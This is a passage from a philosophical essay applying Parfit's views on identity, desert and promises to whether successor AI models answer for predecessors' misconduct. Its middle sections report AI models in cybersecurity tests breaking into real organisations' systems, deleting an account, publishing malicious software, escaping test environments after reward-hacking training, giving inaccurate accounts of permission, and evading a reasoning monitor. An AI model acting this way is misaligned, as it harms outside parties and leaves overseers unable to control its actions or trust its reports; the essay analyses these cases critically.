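The philosopher Robert Merrihew Adams (1989) rejects this inference in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, a long critical notice of the book. Lefty is not the same person as the criminal, whereas ordinary criminals are the same people who committed their crimes, whatever identity consists in. Adams argues that we use the concept of identity partly to settle whose past is whose for purposes such as blame. Someone who comes to think that continuity is enough for identity should therefore also conclude that it is enough for desert.

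By then Parfit had moved closer to the Extreme Claim. In *Comments* (Parfit 1986), a reply to critics in the journal *Ethics*, he doubted that anyone could defensibly deny it. His new argument, as Adams reports it, concerns the replica on Mars whose original is still alive on Earth. Parfit calls the replica Backup and supposes that the original had earlier committed a crime. Most of us would call Backup innocent, although he is as strongly connected to the criminal as we are to ourselves yesterday. For a reductionist, the only reason Backup isn't the criminal is that these connections lack their normal cause, the continued existence of a brain. But most of us would say that Backup is innocent because he is someone else, not because that cause is missing. Parfit infers that we are relying on the further fact, and that if we give it up we should conclude that nobody deserves punishment.

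Adams calls this argument outrageous. When we say that Backup is innocent because he is someone else, we take no position on what makes him someone else. If asked whether they are guilty of their own offences because identity is metaphysically irreducible, most people would say no, they are guilty because they are still themselves. This reply seems right and is Adams's strongest.

Adams also argues that abnormal causes matter to responsibility, since we excuse people who act under hypnosis or the influence of drugs. This is less convincing, because hypnosis affects how someone came to act, while the crime in Parfit's example had normal causes and the abnormal event came afterwards. Adams acknowledges the difference and says only that he sees no clear reason why the second kind of abnormality shouldn't matter.

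Adams then uses Parfit's comparison between people and nations against him. Nearly everyone is a reductionist about nations, yet most of us think that nations can be guilty and deserve things, so desert doesn't seem to require a further fact. But the same comparison supports the moderate claim. Few people think that present-day Norway deserves blame for Viking raids on English monasteries, and a natural explanation is that the links between Norway then and now are weak. Adams's arguments seriously weaken the Extreme Claim but leave the moderate one largely intact.

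The moderate claim has more to fear from the Extreme Claim itself. If nobody deserves punishment, weak connections have nothing to reduce.

### Whether morality should come first

In *Morality and Personal Identity*, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö agrees with Parfit that metaphysics and morality are connected here. But he argues that our moral views should determine how deep a fact identity is, whereas Parfit reasons in the opposite direction.

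On Tännsjö's account, a property is deep if it figures in systematic explanations. Being water is deep because it explains why a liquid boils at 100°C, whereas being a chair explains almost nothing. Being the same person explains little in science, but it may explain a good deal in ethics. On a retributive view, on which wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, the fact that you committed the crime helps to explain why punishing you is fair. If that view is plausible, identity is deep for that reason, and Parfit can't begin by assuming that it is shallow. Tännsjö denies that a fact must matter to science before it can matter to morality. Whether one experience is more pleasant than another plays no role in science, he says, but it matters to any morality that gives weight to happiness.

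Tännsjö is playing devil's advocate. He is a utilitarian and believes that the difference between persons has no moral importance, but he objects that Parfit's theory of identity gives this belief no extra support.

Parfit has two possible replies. One is that we may find retribution plausible only because we tacitly believe in the further fact, in which case its plausibility can't show how deep identity is. The other accepts Tännsjö's method. If we start from moral judgements, we should include the judgement that the laureate deserves less than he did at twenty. Identity can't explain that judgement, because he is the same person throughout, but reduced connectedness can. Tännsjö would probably resist, since he thinks that theories such as retributivism presuppose a definite answer to whether a person has survived. But a retributivist can accept that this question always has a definite answer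 and still think that people who have survived deserve different amounts.

### Less blame, or none below a line

"Weaker links mean less desert" has at least two readings. On the *proportional* reading, if the crime originally deserved punishment *D*, the convict now deserves *D* × *c*, where *c* is the share of normal connectedness that remains. On the *threshold* reading, he deserves all of *D* as long as *c* stays above some line, and nothing once it falls below.

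If a crime originally deserved ten years in prison and the threshold is half of normal connectedness, a convict with 90% of normal connectedness deserves nine years on the proportional reading and ten on the threshold reading. At 60%, he deserves six years or ten, and at 40%, four years or none. The two readings differ most for people who have changed a lot but are still recognisable.

Parfit mostly writes as if he held the proportional reading, with a cut-off for very weak connections. He says his claim implies that statutes of limitations may not cover very serious crimes, which also fits that reading better. On the proportional reading, at 10% of normal connectedness, a murder that deserved thirty years in prison still deserves three, while a brawl that deserved six months deserves under three weeks, probably too little to justify a trial. On the threshold reading, both punishments would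 drop to nothing at the same point. The same would happen on Parfit's own view if 10% were weak enough to trigger his cut-off.

The proportional reading implies that everyone deserves a little less punishment each year, including people who have barely changed. Adams describes something more like a threshold, though he is discussing how much to care about one's own future. He is committed to his future however much his connectedness varies within the range normal for human lives, but a radical enough loss of connectedness might put a possible future outside that commitment. If we applied this to blame, the laureate would still deserve the full punishment, because seventy years of ordinary change is within the normal range, but someone with very advanced dementia might deserve none.

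Any threshold is open to the objection that one lost memory or softened trait can't matter so much. Parfit makes a similar objection to a sharp line between surviving and not surviving. Tännsjö answers that we should compare the people just on either side of the line with the original person, not with each other. Both are very different from him, and it isn't absurd that exactly how different should matter. That might make a line tolerable, but it doesn't tell us where to draw it.

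Both readings leave open which connections count. In *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, a paper on promises, Daniel Palmer objects that Parfit would have to specify which kinds of connection matter, as well as how much, and that no workable scheme could do so. The problem is easier for desert than Palmer suggests. A man who beat up a stranger and has since lost his French and his love of jazz is less connected to his past, but nobody would shorten his sentence for that. It would matter much more if he had lost his violent temper. The relevant traits are presumably those the crime expressed, and a court can often say something about them.

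### Whether blameworthiness fades

If blame depends only on the past, however, no later change can reduce it. In *Still Guilty* (2022), Randolph Clarke defends a thesis he calls PERMANENT, that once someone is blameworthy for an act, they always will be. He considers two challenges. The first, which is close to Parfit's view, is that a wrongdoer is no longer blameworthy once he has lost all the relevant psychological states he had when he did wrong. The second is that enough remorse, punishment or forgiveness can end blameworthiness. Clarke accepts several of the points behind the second challenge but argues that they are compatible with PERMANENT.

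Suppose a man stole from his sister, repaid her and apologised, and she forgave him years ago. It would be unkind and pointless for her to bring it up at every family dinner, but her brother is still the person who was to blame for the theft.

This suggests that Clarke and Parfit disagree less than they first seem to. Parfit writes about deserved punishment, and Clarke about blameworthiness. Someone could hold both that the laureate will always be to blame for the policeman's injury and that he no longer deserves prison for it. Clarke and Parfit disagree only if the punishment a person deserves has to match how blameworthy he is.

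Khoury and Matheson (2018), in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, reject permanence, which they argue is best understood as the claim that personal identity is enough to keep someone blameworthy. None of the leading accounts of identity requires a person to keep any distinctive psychological features, so if permanence were true, blameworthiness would not depend on what the wrongdoer is now like as an individual. Someone who shared only general abilities with his younger self, as Quinquagesima does with Eve, would be as blameworthy as he was the day after the crime. Khoury and Matheson find this unacceptable and conclude that blameworthiness can diminish over time.

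A defender of permanence could compare blameworthiness to authorship. A woman who wrote a novel at twenty is still its author at ninety, even if she dislikes the book and could no longer write a page of it. The comparison seems to work if blaming someone is just identifying who did wrong. It works less well if blame also involves resentment or a demand for an apology, because we direct these at the person as she is now, and it is reasonable to ask what in her we are responding to. If blame does involve these, Khoury and Matheson have the stronger argument.

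Other philosophers have separated responsibility from identity. David Shoemaker has argued that an act can be someone's own, in the sense that matters for responsibility, even if that person is not identical to the one who performed it. *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) uses "agent" for the moral notion and "person" for the metaphysical one, which allows that the two may not coincide. These views share Parfit's starting point, that identity need not be what matters, but don't require his further claim that every weakening of connectedness reduces desert.

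In a doctoral dissertation for the University of Gothenburg, Hadi Fazeli argues instead that blameworthiness diminishes when wrongdoers receive the harm they deserve, and otherwise persists even after they die. On this view, if the laureate has changed but never suffered for the brawl, he is as blameworthy at ninety as he was at twenty, although seventy years of guilt might count as suffering.

### Escaping blame by changing

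If weaker links mean less desert, a wrongdoer might be able to escape blame by becoming someone else, or by claiming that he has. Parfit answers the second worry in *Reasons and Persons*. A man who robbed a bank this morning can say that only his past self did it, but others can more plausibly reply, "It was you". We have some choice about when to speak of a new self, but we can do so insincerely, and other people can notice.

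This doesn't help with a wrongdoer who really has changed. *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, a paper on splitting cases like Lefty and Righty, begins with someone who was vicious when he did wrong last week and is now virtuous. Many people believe that he ought to be punished even though it would benefit nobody. This belief counts against the proportional reading if his transformation severed most of his connections to his earlier self. But he might have lost only his cruelty and kept his memories, plans, friendships and sense of humour, in which case he would still be closely connected to the man who did wrong.

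Brain interventions could make the problem harder. *D. Parfit's Reductionism's Challenges to Criminal Law Theories* rejects Parfit's denial of deserved punishment as inconsistent. It also warns that, combined with his view of persons, a growing power to change people in this way would create serious moral dilemmas for some utilitarian theories. Suppose that, the night before his trial, a fraudster takes a drug that replaces his character. Parfit says that we need to know the cause of a change, and here the cause is the fraudster's own plan to avoid punishment. The man on trial is therefore the product of an intention that the fraudster formed and carried out, which is a direct connection between them. But it is only one connection, and if desert were strictly proportional to connectedness, he would deserve very little.

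Parfit has two better answers. First, deterrence doesn't depend on desert, so a court could still punish the man in the dock to discourage other people from taking the drug. Second, if connectedness is a large part of what matters in survival, as Parfit's theory holds, the fraudster avoids prison only by giving up much of what he wanted his freedom for.

A wrongdoer who repents also changes, but repenting ties him to the act, because he has to remember it and regard it as his own. Some philosophers have objected that no amount of repentance can make a blameworthy person stop being blameworthy. Khoury argued in *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness* that this objection rests on a mistaken assumption. If he is right, repentance can reduce what a person deserves while strengthening one of the links to the crime. Connectedness would then explain at most part of why blame fades,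 and the kind of change would matter as well as its size.

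## Whether a successor answers for its predecessor's misconduct

A successor can inherit blame only if its predecessor was to blame, and many philosophers and lawyers doubt that any AI model has ever been to blame for anything.

### Whether models can be to blame

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adopt what they call the standard view, that an AI system can cause harm but only people and institutions can be morally responsible or legally liable for it. Supporters of this view agree that machines lack something moral agents need, but disagree about whether it is consciousness, understanding or the capacity to act on reasons of one's own. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that companies might fail the same tests, since companies aren't conscious either, but reply that a company's moral agency reduces to that of its members, who can choose and understand.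 On this view, replacing a model changes very little about who is responsible, because the people responsible for the old model mostly still work at the firm and the new model has no blame to inherit.

There is also a political reason not to hold models responsible. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026), a column for Fortune, quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks that describing models as rogues makes them harder to control. It also quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, deployer, client and user can each say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. A retired model would fit easily on that list, because nobody loses anything by blaming it.

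Some writers think models already meet most of the conditions for blame. The blogger timfduffy argues in *Should we consider LLMs morally responsible for their actions?* that a responsible agent must be able to take reasons into account, and that a good argument can change a model's mind. Models also seem to have about as much free will as we do, since weights, context and chance determine their actions much as genes, environment and chance determine ours. The remaining difficulty is desert, which on some theories requires the kind of consciousness humans have, and timfduffy claims to have no clue whether models have it.

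The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* questions whether being able to reason makes an AI responsible for what it does. Until recently, everything that could explain its actions could also be held to account, so nobody had to ask whether one was possible without the other. A commenter argues that a language model can explain its actions but can't be held to account, because it can't make amends or pay a penalty, nobody can compel it to do anything, and it has no continuing existence as one coherent thing. Some of these limits depend only on current arrangements, since an agent with a budget could pay a fine. The point about continuing existence is harder to answer, and it matters most when a developer replaces the model.

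If models can be to blame, we still have to decide what bears the blame. timfduffy leans towards the single instance, meaning the model as it runs in one conversation, and compares instances to branches in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics. It would be unfair to blame you for what another version of you did in a branch that split off long ago, though perhaps fair if the split was very recent. On this view, a new model isn't to blame for what the old one did, and neither is the old model in a new conversation.

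We can consider Parfit's four grounds for acting against a wrongdoer (reform, prevention, deterrence and desert) without settling this dispute. Only desert clearly requires that someone be to blame. A car maker, for example, recalls cars with bad brakes without thinking that the brakes deserve it. The four grounds apply very differently, as a real case shows.

### The breaches that Anthropic disclosed

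On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the computer systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were taking a standard test in which they had to find hidden information on a simulated network. The instructions told them that they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left one open.

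Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, and 15 outside machines ran it. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's system and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by 24 July, the day it released Claude Opus 5. The public learned what Opus 4.7 had done six days after that release.

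In July Anthropic called the breaches closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised that judgement some weeks later in a longer assessment, where it said it now thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on. It also admitted relying too heavily on what the models said they believed. The assessment added a fourth breach, from January, by an early version of Opus 4.6. Seth had said in August that the models were only doing what people told them, but nobody had told them to attack real companies.

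Anthropic's experiments also bear on whether these models can respond to reasons. Anthropic restarted Opus 4.7 from points in the recorded attack, sometimes after changing the evidence. The model acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays, and in about 67% when a record was added showing that the business was years old. Adding a notice that access was not permitted lowered the figure to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but wrongly assumed it was part of the exercise. It looks more like a careless agent than one that can't understand permission.

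Mythos 5 did worse. Evidence that its targets were real made it more likely to say so, but hardly changed what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous. It stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier. We would probably consider a person impaired if they forgot an instruction that quickly, and timfduffy accepts that such limits should reduce a model's accountability. Porter and colleagues could accept these results and still deny that either model is to blame, since a guide dog also responds when its owner says no.

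### Reform and prevention

If we want to reform a wrongdoer or prevent him from doing more harm, we need to know what he is like now. Anthropic seems to have done little to the old models themselves. It did not announce that it would withdraw or retrain Opus 4.7, either in its July disclosure or a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside partners still had access to Mythos 5, which runs without cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic was drafting rules for those partners. It mostly changed the models' surroundings. It paused cybersecurity tests and some of its riskier training, installed a monitor that can block an escape attempt as it happens, and asked outside testers to seal their test networks and state clearly what is off limits.

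Anthropic tested whether newer models would behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The researchers also placed the two newer models at the points in the old transcripts just before the harm. Both generally backed off more often than the original models had, except that Opus 5 backed off less often than the original in the research model's transcript. Anthropic is cautious about these results, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation.

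Better training for Opus 5 does not necessarily reform Opus 4.7. If a school improves its teaching after a former pupil commits a crime, the improvement does not reform the pupil. The comparison is weaker if the developer makes the new model by further training the old one's weights, since the training then improves something of the wrongdoer. Even then, the old weights may still exist, and anyone who runs them gets the old behaviour.

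It is also unclear whether a model is the right thing to reform. Anthropic suspects that the incidents came partly from flawed training tasks that reward cheating or can't be completed without it. To test this, it trained an Opus-class model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, the model then broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems, while the same model before this training did nothing as bad. In the spring, the company had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for repair, but human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks. If these tasks and review habits caused the incidents, the company needs reforming, because they can outlast any one version of the model.

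The 30% figure is a good reason to restrict Opus 5 as a preventive measure, although Opus 5 had no part in the breaches. With a person, that lack of involvement would be a serious objection, because we don't lock people up for crimes they might commit. With a model, prevention mostly means a sealed network and a monitor, which probably do the model little harm even if it has interests. The developer can also learn from the predecessor's misconduct what to test for. Before the breaches, Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity test that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. It now has such a test and can run it on every later version.

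Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the original breaches. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A newer model reviewing an older one's work could make the same mistake.

### Deterrence and the twins

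Deterrence has to work before someone does wrong, so Parfit argues that it depends on whether people care what will happen to their later selves. For a model, the question is whether Opus 4.7, when it was about to attack a real company, would have cared what Anthropic or a court later did to Opus 5.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that law could deter AI agents directly, whether or not they are conscious. An agent needs only to have goals and respond to negative consequences, and they note that even bacteria change course to avoid toxins. But a penalty deters only if it falls on whatever has the goals that led to the act. In their example of identical twins, Anna is blamed whenever either she or Betty behaves badly, so the blame does not deter Betty.

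If Betty doesn't care about her twin Anna, punishing Anna for what Betty does won't affect Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents and punish whichever one acted. But if each twin is satisfied as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes so that Betty stays free to pursue their common aims. She may also give Betty all her property so that no court can seize it. In that case, the law has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both whenever either misbehaves.

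If we put Opus 4.7 in Betty's place and Opus 5 in Anna's, penalising Opus 5 for Opus 4.7's misconduct is pointless if the two have separate goals. If they share goals, penalising Opus 5 alone still fails while Opus 4.7 is running, because either model's success would achieve those goals. The penalty would have to apply to every version that shares them.

Model versions also differ from the twins in that one of them usually disappears. Once a developer retires and deletes a model, nobody can penalise it, so the only lasting threat that could have influenced it is one against its successors. A model that cared about its successors would therefore have a reason to behave well until it was retired, but one that didn't could expect to escape punishment once retired.

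In the 2026 breaches, the models seem to have had separate goals. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no aims beyond the assigned task. A threat to Opus 5 would probably not have moved Opus 4.7, which had spent hours looking for one piece of hidden information. In the replays, a clear prohibition stopped it every time, and a prohibition is much easier to give than a threat. timfduffy makes a related argument against rewarding and punishing models. Incentives work only while we control the models, so it is better to build ones that want to be good.

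Arbel and colleagues could reply that instructions won't always be enough. They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. It would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, since the company often can't foresee a rampage and the employee can simply not do it. As AI agents work for longer with less supervision, more of their misconduct may be like this. But Anthropic or Irregular could have prevented these breaches by checking the connection, so here the people in charge are the ones to deter.

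Making models care about their successors might let the law deter misconduct, but it would also give the models a reason to hide things for their successors' benefit.

### Desert, copies and several successors

Of the four grounds, only desert depends on the links between a newer model and an older one. If we assume the older model deserved blame, and Parfit is right that weaker links mean less desert, we need to know how much of whatever led to the misconduct survives in the newer model.

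Test results alone can't settle how much blame Mythos 5.1 deserves for Mythos 5's misconduct. Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in 80% of the simulations and Mythos 5.1 in 30%, but that doesn't make Mythos 5.1 three-eighths to blame, because the figures measure only resemblance. Opus 5 also scored about 30%, and it belongs to a different line of models. A competitor's model with no connection to Mythos 5 might score 30% too, and nobody would blame it for what Mythos 5 did. Relation R also requires the right kind of cause. Recklessness in Mythos 5.1 would link it to Mythos 5 only if it came from Mythos 5, perhaps through shared weights or training on its outputs.

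Anthropic searched its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no definitive cause. If the cause turns out to be flawed training tasks that several models went through, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are like two brothers who grew up in the same violent home. We might watch both because both may be dangerous, but neither deserves punishment for the other's crimes.

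Copies raise a similar question within one version. Four separate runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Whether that counts as one wrongdoer acting four times or as four wrongdoers depends on whether responsibility belongs to the weights or to each conversation. Other copies, presumably helping people with essays and spreadsheets at the time, had the same character as those four runs but none of their memories or intentions.

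The comparison with branching worlds suggests that very similar copies might share responsibility, but the case of the research model makes this hard to accept. In July Anthropic was encouraged that the model had stopped attacking by itself. When researchers replayed the moment, though, it kept attacking in most of the replays. If those replays had been real, the run that stopped would have split from the others only moments earlier. On this view, it would share the blame for their attacks even though it had called off its own. It seems better to judge each run by what it did. The proportion of runs that attack is a fact about the weights, and it matters for prevention.

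Desert is especially hard to assign when a model has several successors. On Parfit's account, each can be as closely linked to the predecessor as it would be if the others didn't exist. Suppose that a wrong deserves punishment *D* and that three successors each keep 60% of the relevant links. On the proportional reading, each deserves 0.6*D*, and together they deserve 1.8*D*, nearly twice what the wrongdoer deserved. The developer could increase the total by releasing a fourth. This may be harmless if blame is only an attitude, since we can think badly of three models as easily as one. But the compensation owed can't grow with the number of successors, because a company that lost its records lost them only once.

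### Who answered for the breaches

Neither the July disclosure nor the August post contains an apology. Anthropic wrote in July that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A blameless postmortem looks for causes without assigning blame, usually so that staff will report mistakes freely. It is a good way to find out what went wrong, but a company that has just lost its users' data might still want someone to say "we did this", and Anthropic's wording stops short of that admission.

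Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, three days after identifying the breaches. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the breaches. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. It has since agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR will have access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks.

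OpenAI handled a similar case differently. On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model that the company was evaluating gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). OpenAI says the model saw no personal health records. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the start of his evidence to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney, where Sam Altman had declined to appear.

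According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also said that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

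Kwon said that the breach should not have happened, but much of his apology concerned the late notice, which was the fault of people and not of a model. The committee didn't need a theory of model identity to question him. He spoke for the company that had trained the model, run the test and sent the email, and that will still exist when its current models are gone.

Anthropic gave notice three days after it learned of its breaches, while OpenAI took at least ten. Measured from the breaches themselves, the delays look similar. Medicare's operator was notified 84 days after OpenAI's breach. The earliest breaches in Anthropic's July disclosure date from April, so notice came at least 88 days later, and notice of the January breach took at least six months.

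### Apology, disclosure and repair by a successor

Someone who apologises properly admits what she did, accepts that it was wrong, and commits to behaving differently. Opus 5 could say that the attack by Opus 4.7 was wrong. It could commit only to its own conduct, and the 30% figure suggests that this commitment would be less reliable than it sounds. Whether it could truthfully say "I did it" depends on what "I" refers to, and on most of the possible meanings it could not.

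People sometimes apologise for things they didn't do. In 2008 the Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd apologised in Parliament to Indigenous people whom earlier governments had taken from their families as children. He could do so because he spoke for an institution that still existed and had the power to change what it did. Kwon's apology was of the same kind. A new model is not in that position unless its developer puts it there. If Anthropic instructed Claude to apologise to the victims on its behalf, the apology would be Anthropic's, delivered by Claude.

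An unprompted apology from a model is also weak evidence, because models' admissions depend heavily on how they are questioned. In replays, Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the real company's system, and it said yes 75% of the time. When then asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that it had none. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when told that its answer was a private note. Anna's confessions are another reason for caution. A successor that readily takes the blame could satisfy a victim who would otherwise have pursued the company.

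The closest thing to an admission by the wrongdoer itself came from one of these replays. The researchers restarted Opus 4.7 near the end of its attack and questioned it. It told them, and no one else, that it should have stopped as soon as it realised that it had reached a real system, and it listed things it should not have done. If Chalmers is right that we talk to a thread, held together by the record of a conversation, they may have been questioning the same party that carried out the attack, or a branch of it. Opus 5 could continue the same record and say the same things.

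Suppose Opus 4.7 deleted someone's account, and that person complains to Opus 5. "I'm sorry I did that" would probably be false, and "that wasn't me" would be true on most views but wouldn't help. Without accepting any blame, Opus 5 could give a better answer by saying what Anthropic has disclosed, agreeing that the deletion was wrong, and telling the person how to reach someone at the company who can act.

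The duty to disclose doesn't depend on blame either. An accountant who takes over a client's books and finds that her predecessor hid a loss isn't to blame for it, but she would be wrong to keep quiet. Her duty comes from the job and from what she now knows. Porter and colleagues call this kind of duty role-responsibility and deny that an AI system can have it. If they are right, the duty belongs to the people who run the successor, who can meet it partly by building a model that reports what it finds.

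Models already do some of this work. After the fourth breach was discovered, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic's earlier search, which also relied on AI, had missed the fourth. A successor that tends to explain away evidence as its predecessor did may accept the predecessor's excuses, so it shouldn't be the only reviewer.

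Repairing harm mostly takes money and access, and a model normally has neither of its own. Porter and colleagues treat a causal connection to the harm as necessary for liability, setting aside complications where one party answers for another. Anthropic has such a connection to the April breaches, but Opus 5 does not. If the victim agreed, Opus 5 could still help, for instance by working out which records its predecessor changed. But a company whose systems one Claude model has already entered uninvited might reasonably prefer to have people do the work and bill Anthropic for it.

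## Whether a promise made by one version binds the next

A company can pay for the damage a retired model did without deciding what its new model owes anyone, but the old model's promises are harder to set aside because someone still has to keep them.

Suppose a café chain uses an AI agent for purchasing. The agent agrees to buy 1,000 kilograms of beans a month for five years from Rosa, who owns a small coffee roastery, at $12 a kilogram. The going rate is $14, and Rosa accepts less because the deal is long. She also spends $90,000 on a second roasting machine, which she expects to recover at $1.50 a kilogram over the 60,000 kilograms in the deal. After 18 months the chain replaces the agent's model, and the going rate drops to $9. The new model calculates that buying elsewhere for the remaining 42 months would save the chain $126,000.

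The old model also wrote to Rosa, "I expect we'll order more next year" and "I'll give you three months' warning before I cut an order." Neither statement is in the contract.

### The clean slate

After discussing the convict, Parfit turns to promises. He supposes that a man is now only weakly connected to himself at the time he made a promise, and asks whether the later self starts "with a clean slate". If an important fact may matter less when it holds to a lesser degree, as Parfit assumed for desert, then his view of identity makes it more plausible that the answer is yes. He adds that his view also makes more plausible the belief, held by some people, that only short-term promises carry moral weight. Five years is a short time in most people's lives, but a model might go through ten or more versions in that time.

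Someone making a promise might try to prevent this by wording it more broadly, such as "I, and all my later selves, shall help you." Parfit thinks it is plausible to reply that I can bind only my present self, because this claim resembles the obvious truth that I can bind only myself. If the old model had told Rosa that it and every later model would buy her beans, it would have been like a tenant promising that the next tenant will water the garden.

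But the tenant can promise to leave a note about the garden and to ask the landlord to put watering in the next lease. People can commit to steps now that make it likely a promise will be kept later, as Parfit's young Russian nobleman does when he signs away his land before his ideals can fade. The old model could have promised to record the deal in its files and tell the chain's managers about it, and it could have kept that promise in full before it was replaced.

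Parfit's reply also fails when the company makes the promise. If the café chain tells Rosa that it will buy her beans whichever model does its purchasing, the chain binds only itself, because the models are its means of buying.

The clean slate doesn't follow from Parfit's view. He notes that it perhaps makes sense to believe that we inherit our parents' commitments, and if so, we can believe that later selves inherit the commitments of earlier ones. So even someone who thinks of a changed man as almost a different person can hold him to his word. But Parfit adds that most of us don't think our children are bound by our commitments, and that people who accept his view may become more inclined to think the same about their later selves.

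Parfit's other qualification is that the principle of commitment seems less vulnerable than the principle of desert, since it is conventional or "artificial" and this may protect it from a change of view about the facts. He says this about weight, meaning how much promises count even for someone who has hardly changed. He doesn't say that convention also protects promises when the promisor has changed a great deal. Rosa needs to know whether it does, and that depends on why promises bind anyone.

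### What promises are for

Palmer argues that Parfit's view defeats the purpose of promising. We ask people to promise because we want them to remain committed even if they change. If a promise had its full strength only while the promisor stayed the same, we would hardly need it, since we already know he is willing now. Rosa needed a five-year agreement for the day when the agent, or whatever had replaced it, would prefer to buy from someone else. While the going rate was $14 and the agent wanted her beans at $12, she could sell to it without one.

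This is a strong objection, but it doesn't show that every promise survives every change. Palmer himself accepts that we wouldn't blame a soldier for breaking his word by revealing a secret under torture. He thinks we can explain such cases by other moral considerations, without supposing that the soldier has become a different self.

Palmer also finds it hard to make sense of a promise that weakens by degrees. If I promise to keep a secret, what would it mean to be only partly obliged to keep it? One answer is that weaker reasons can outweigh a weaker promise. A sick child is a good enough reason to break a promise to meet a friend for lunch, and a good film isn't, but the film might be if the promise weakened enough. Suppose the agreement with Rosa at first outweighed any saving up to $150,000, and that a promise loses strength in proportion to lost connectedness. If the new model keeps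 80% of the old one's dispositions, the agreement now outweighs savings only up to $120,000, and the chain may drop Rosa to save $126,000.

So fading promises make sense, but they would be of little use to Rosa. She can't measure how much of the old model survives in the new one, and the chain probably can't either. Any such measure would also depend on dispositions unrelated to coffee, such as a tendency to use bullet points.

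### Expectations

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argues that promises bind because of the expectations they create. Roughly, if I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be assured of it, and all this is clear to both of us, then I must do it unless you release me or I have some special justification. Scanlon thinks nobody could reasonably reject this principle, because you have good reason to want assurance and I could have avoided the burden by warning you or saying nothing.

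Rosa's situation did not change when the chain replaced the model. She still has the machine and has recovered only $27,000 of its cost. If her expectations are what matters, her claim is as strong as it was before.

But Scanlon's principle binds whoever gave the assurance. The new model gave Rosa no assurance and had no chance to warn her or keep quiet. If it were the only other party to the deal, it could reasonably object to being held to someone else's words. The café chain can't make this objection, because it gave the agent the job of dealing with suppliers and could have told them that the agent's agreements would lapse when the model changed. On this theory, a change of model therefore affects who owes Rosa something but has little effect on whether she is owed anything.

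Under this theory, the answer also depends on what Rosa could reasonably expect. If every email from the agent had carried a notice that its agreements lasted only as long as the current model, she would have had no assurance beyond that, and would probably have charged $14 and kept her old machine. Without a notice, she could assume that a change of model matters no more than a change of purchasing manager. As people get used to models being replaced, suppliers may start to ask whether an agreement will outlast the current one.

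### The practice of promising

David Hume thought promising was a human invention. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, he describes two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Both would gain by helping each other, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose part of their harvest. Promising solves the problem, because someone who uses the accepted words risks never being trusted again if he breaks his promise.

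In "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), John Rawls argues that someone who has made a promise can't decide afresh whether keeping it would be best overall, because the point of promising is to give up that freedom. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argues that the practice binds individuals because it is unfair to use a just practice for your own ends and then refuse to do your part.

On this theory, a change in the promisor matters only if the rules of the practice make it matter, and for people they mostly don't. *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020) mentions St Paul, whose conversion on the road to Damascus is a famous case of a single sharp change. If Paul had borrowed money the week before, few people would think his conversion cancelled the debt.

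The practice of promising has no settled rule for AI models. The most useful rule would probably bind each new version to the commitments that earlier versions had authority to make. If each new version cancelled the promises of the last, nobody would rely on a five-year agreement with an AI agent. Roasters would charge $14 or ask for payment in advance, and café chains would be worse off too. If successors were bound by everything their predecessors had said, companies would hesitate to let models talk to suppliers at all, because models make many careless statements.

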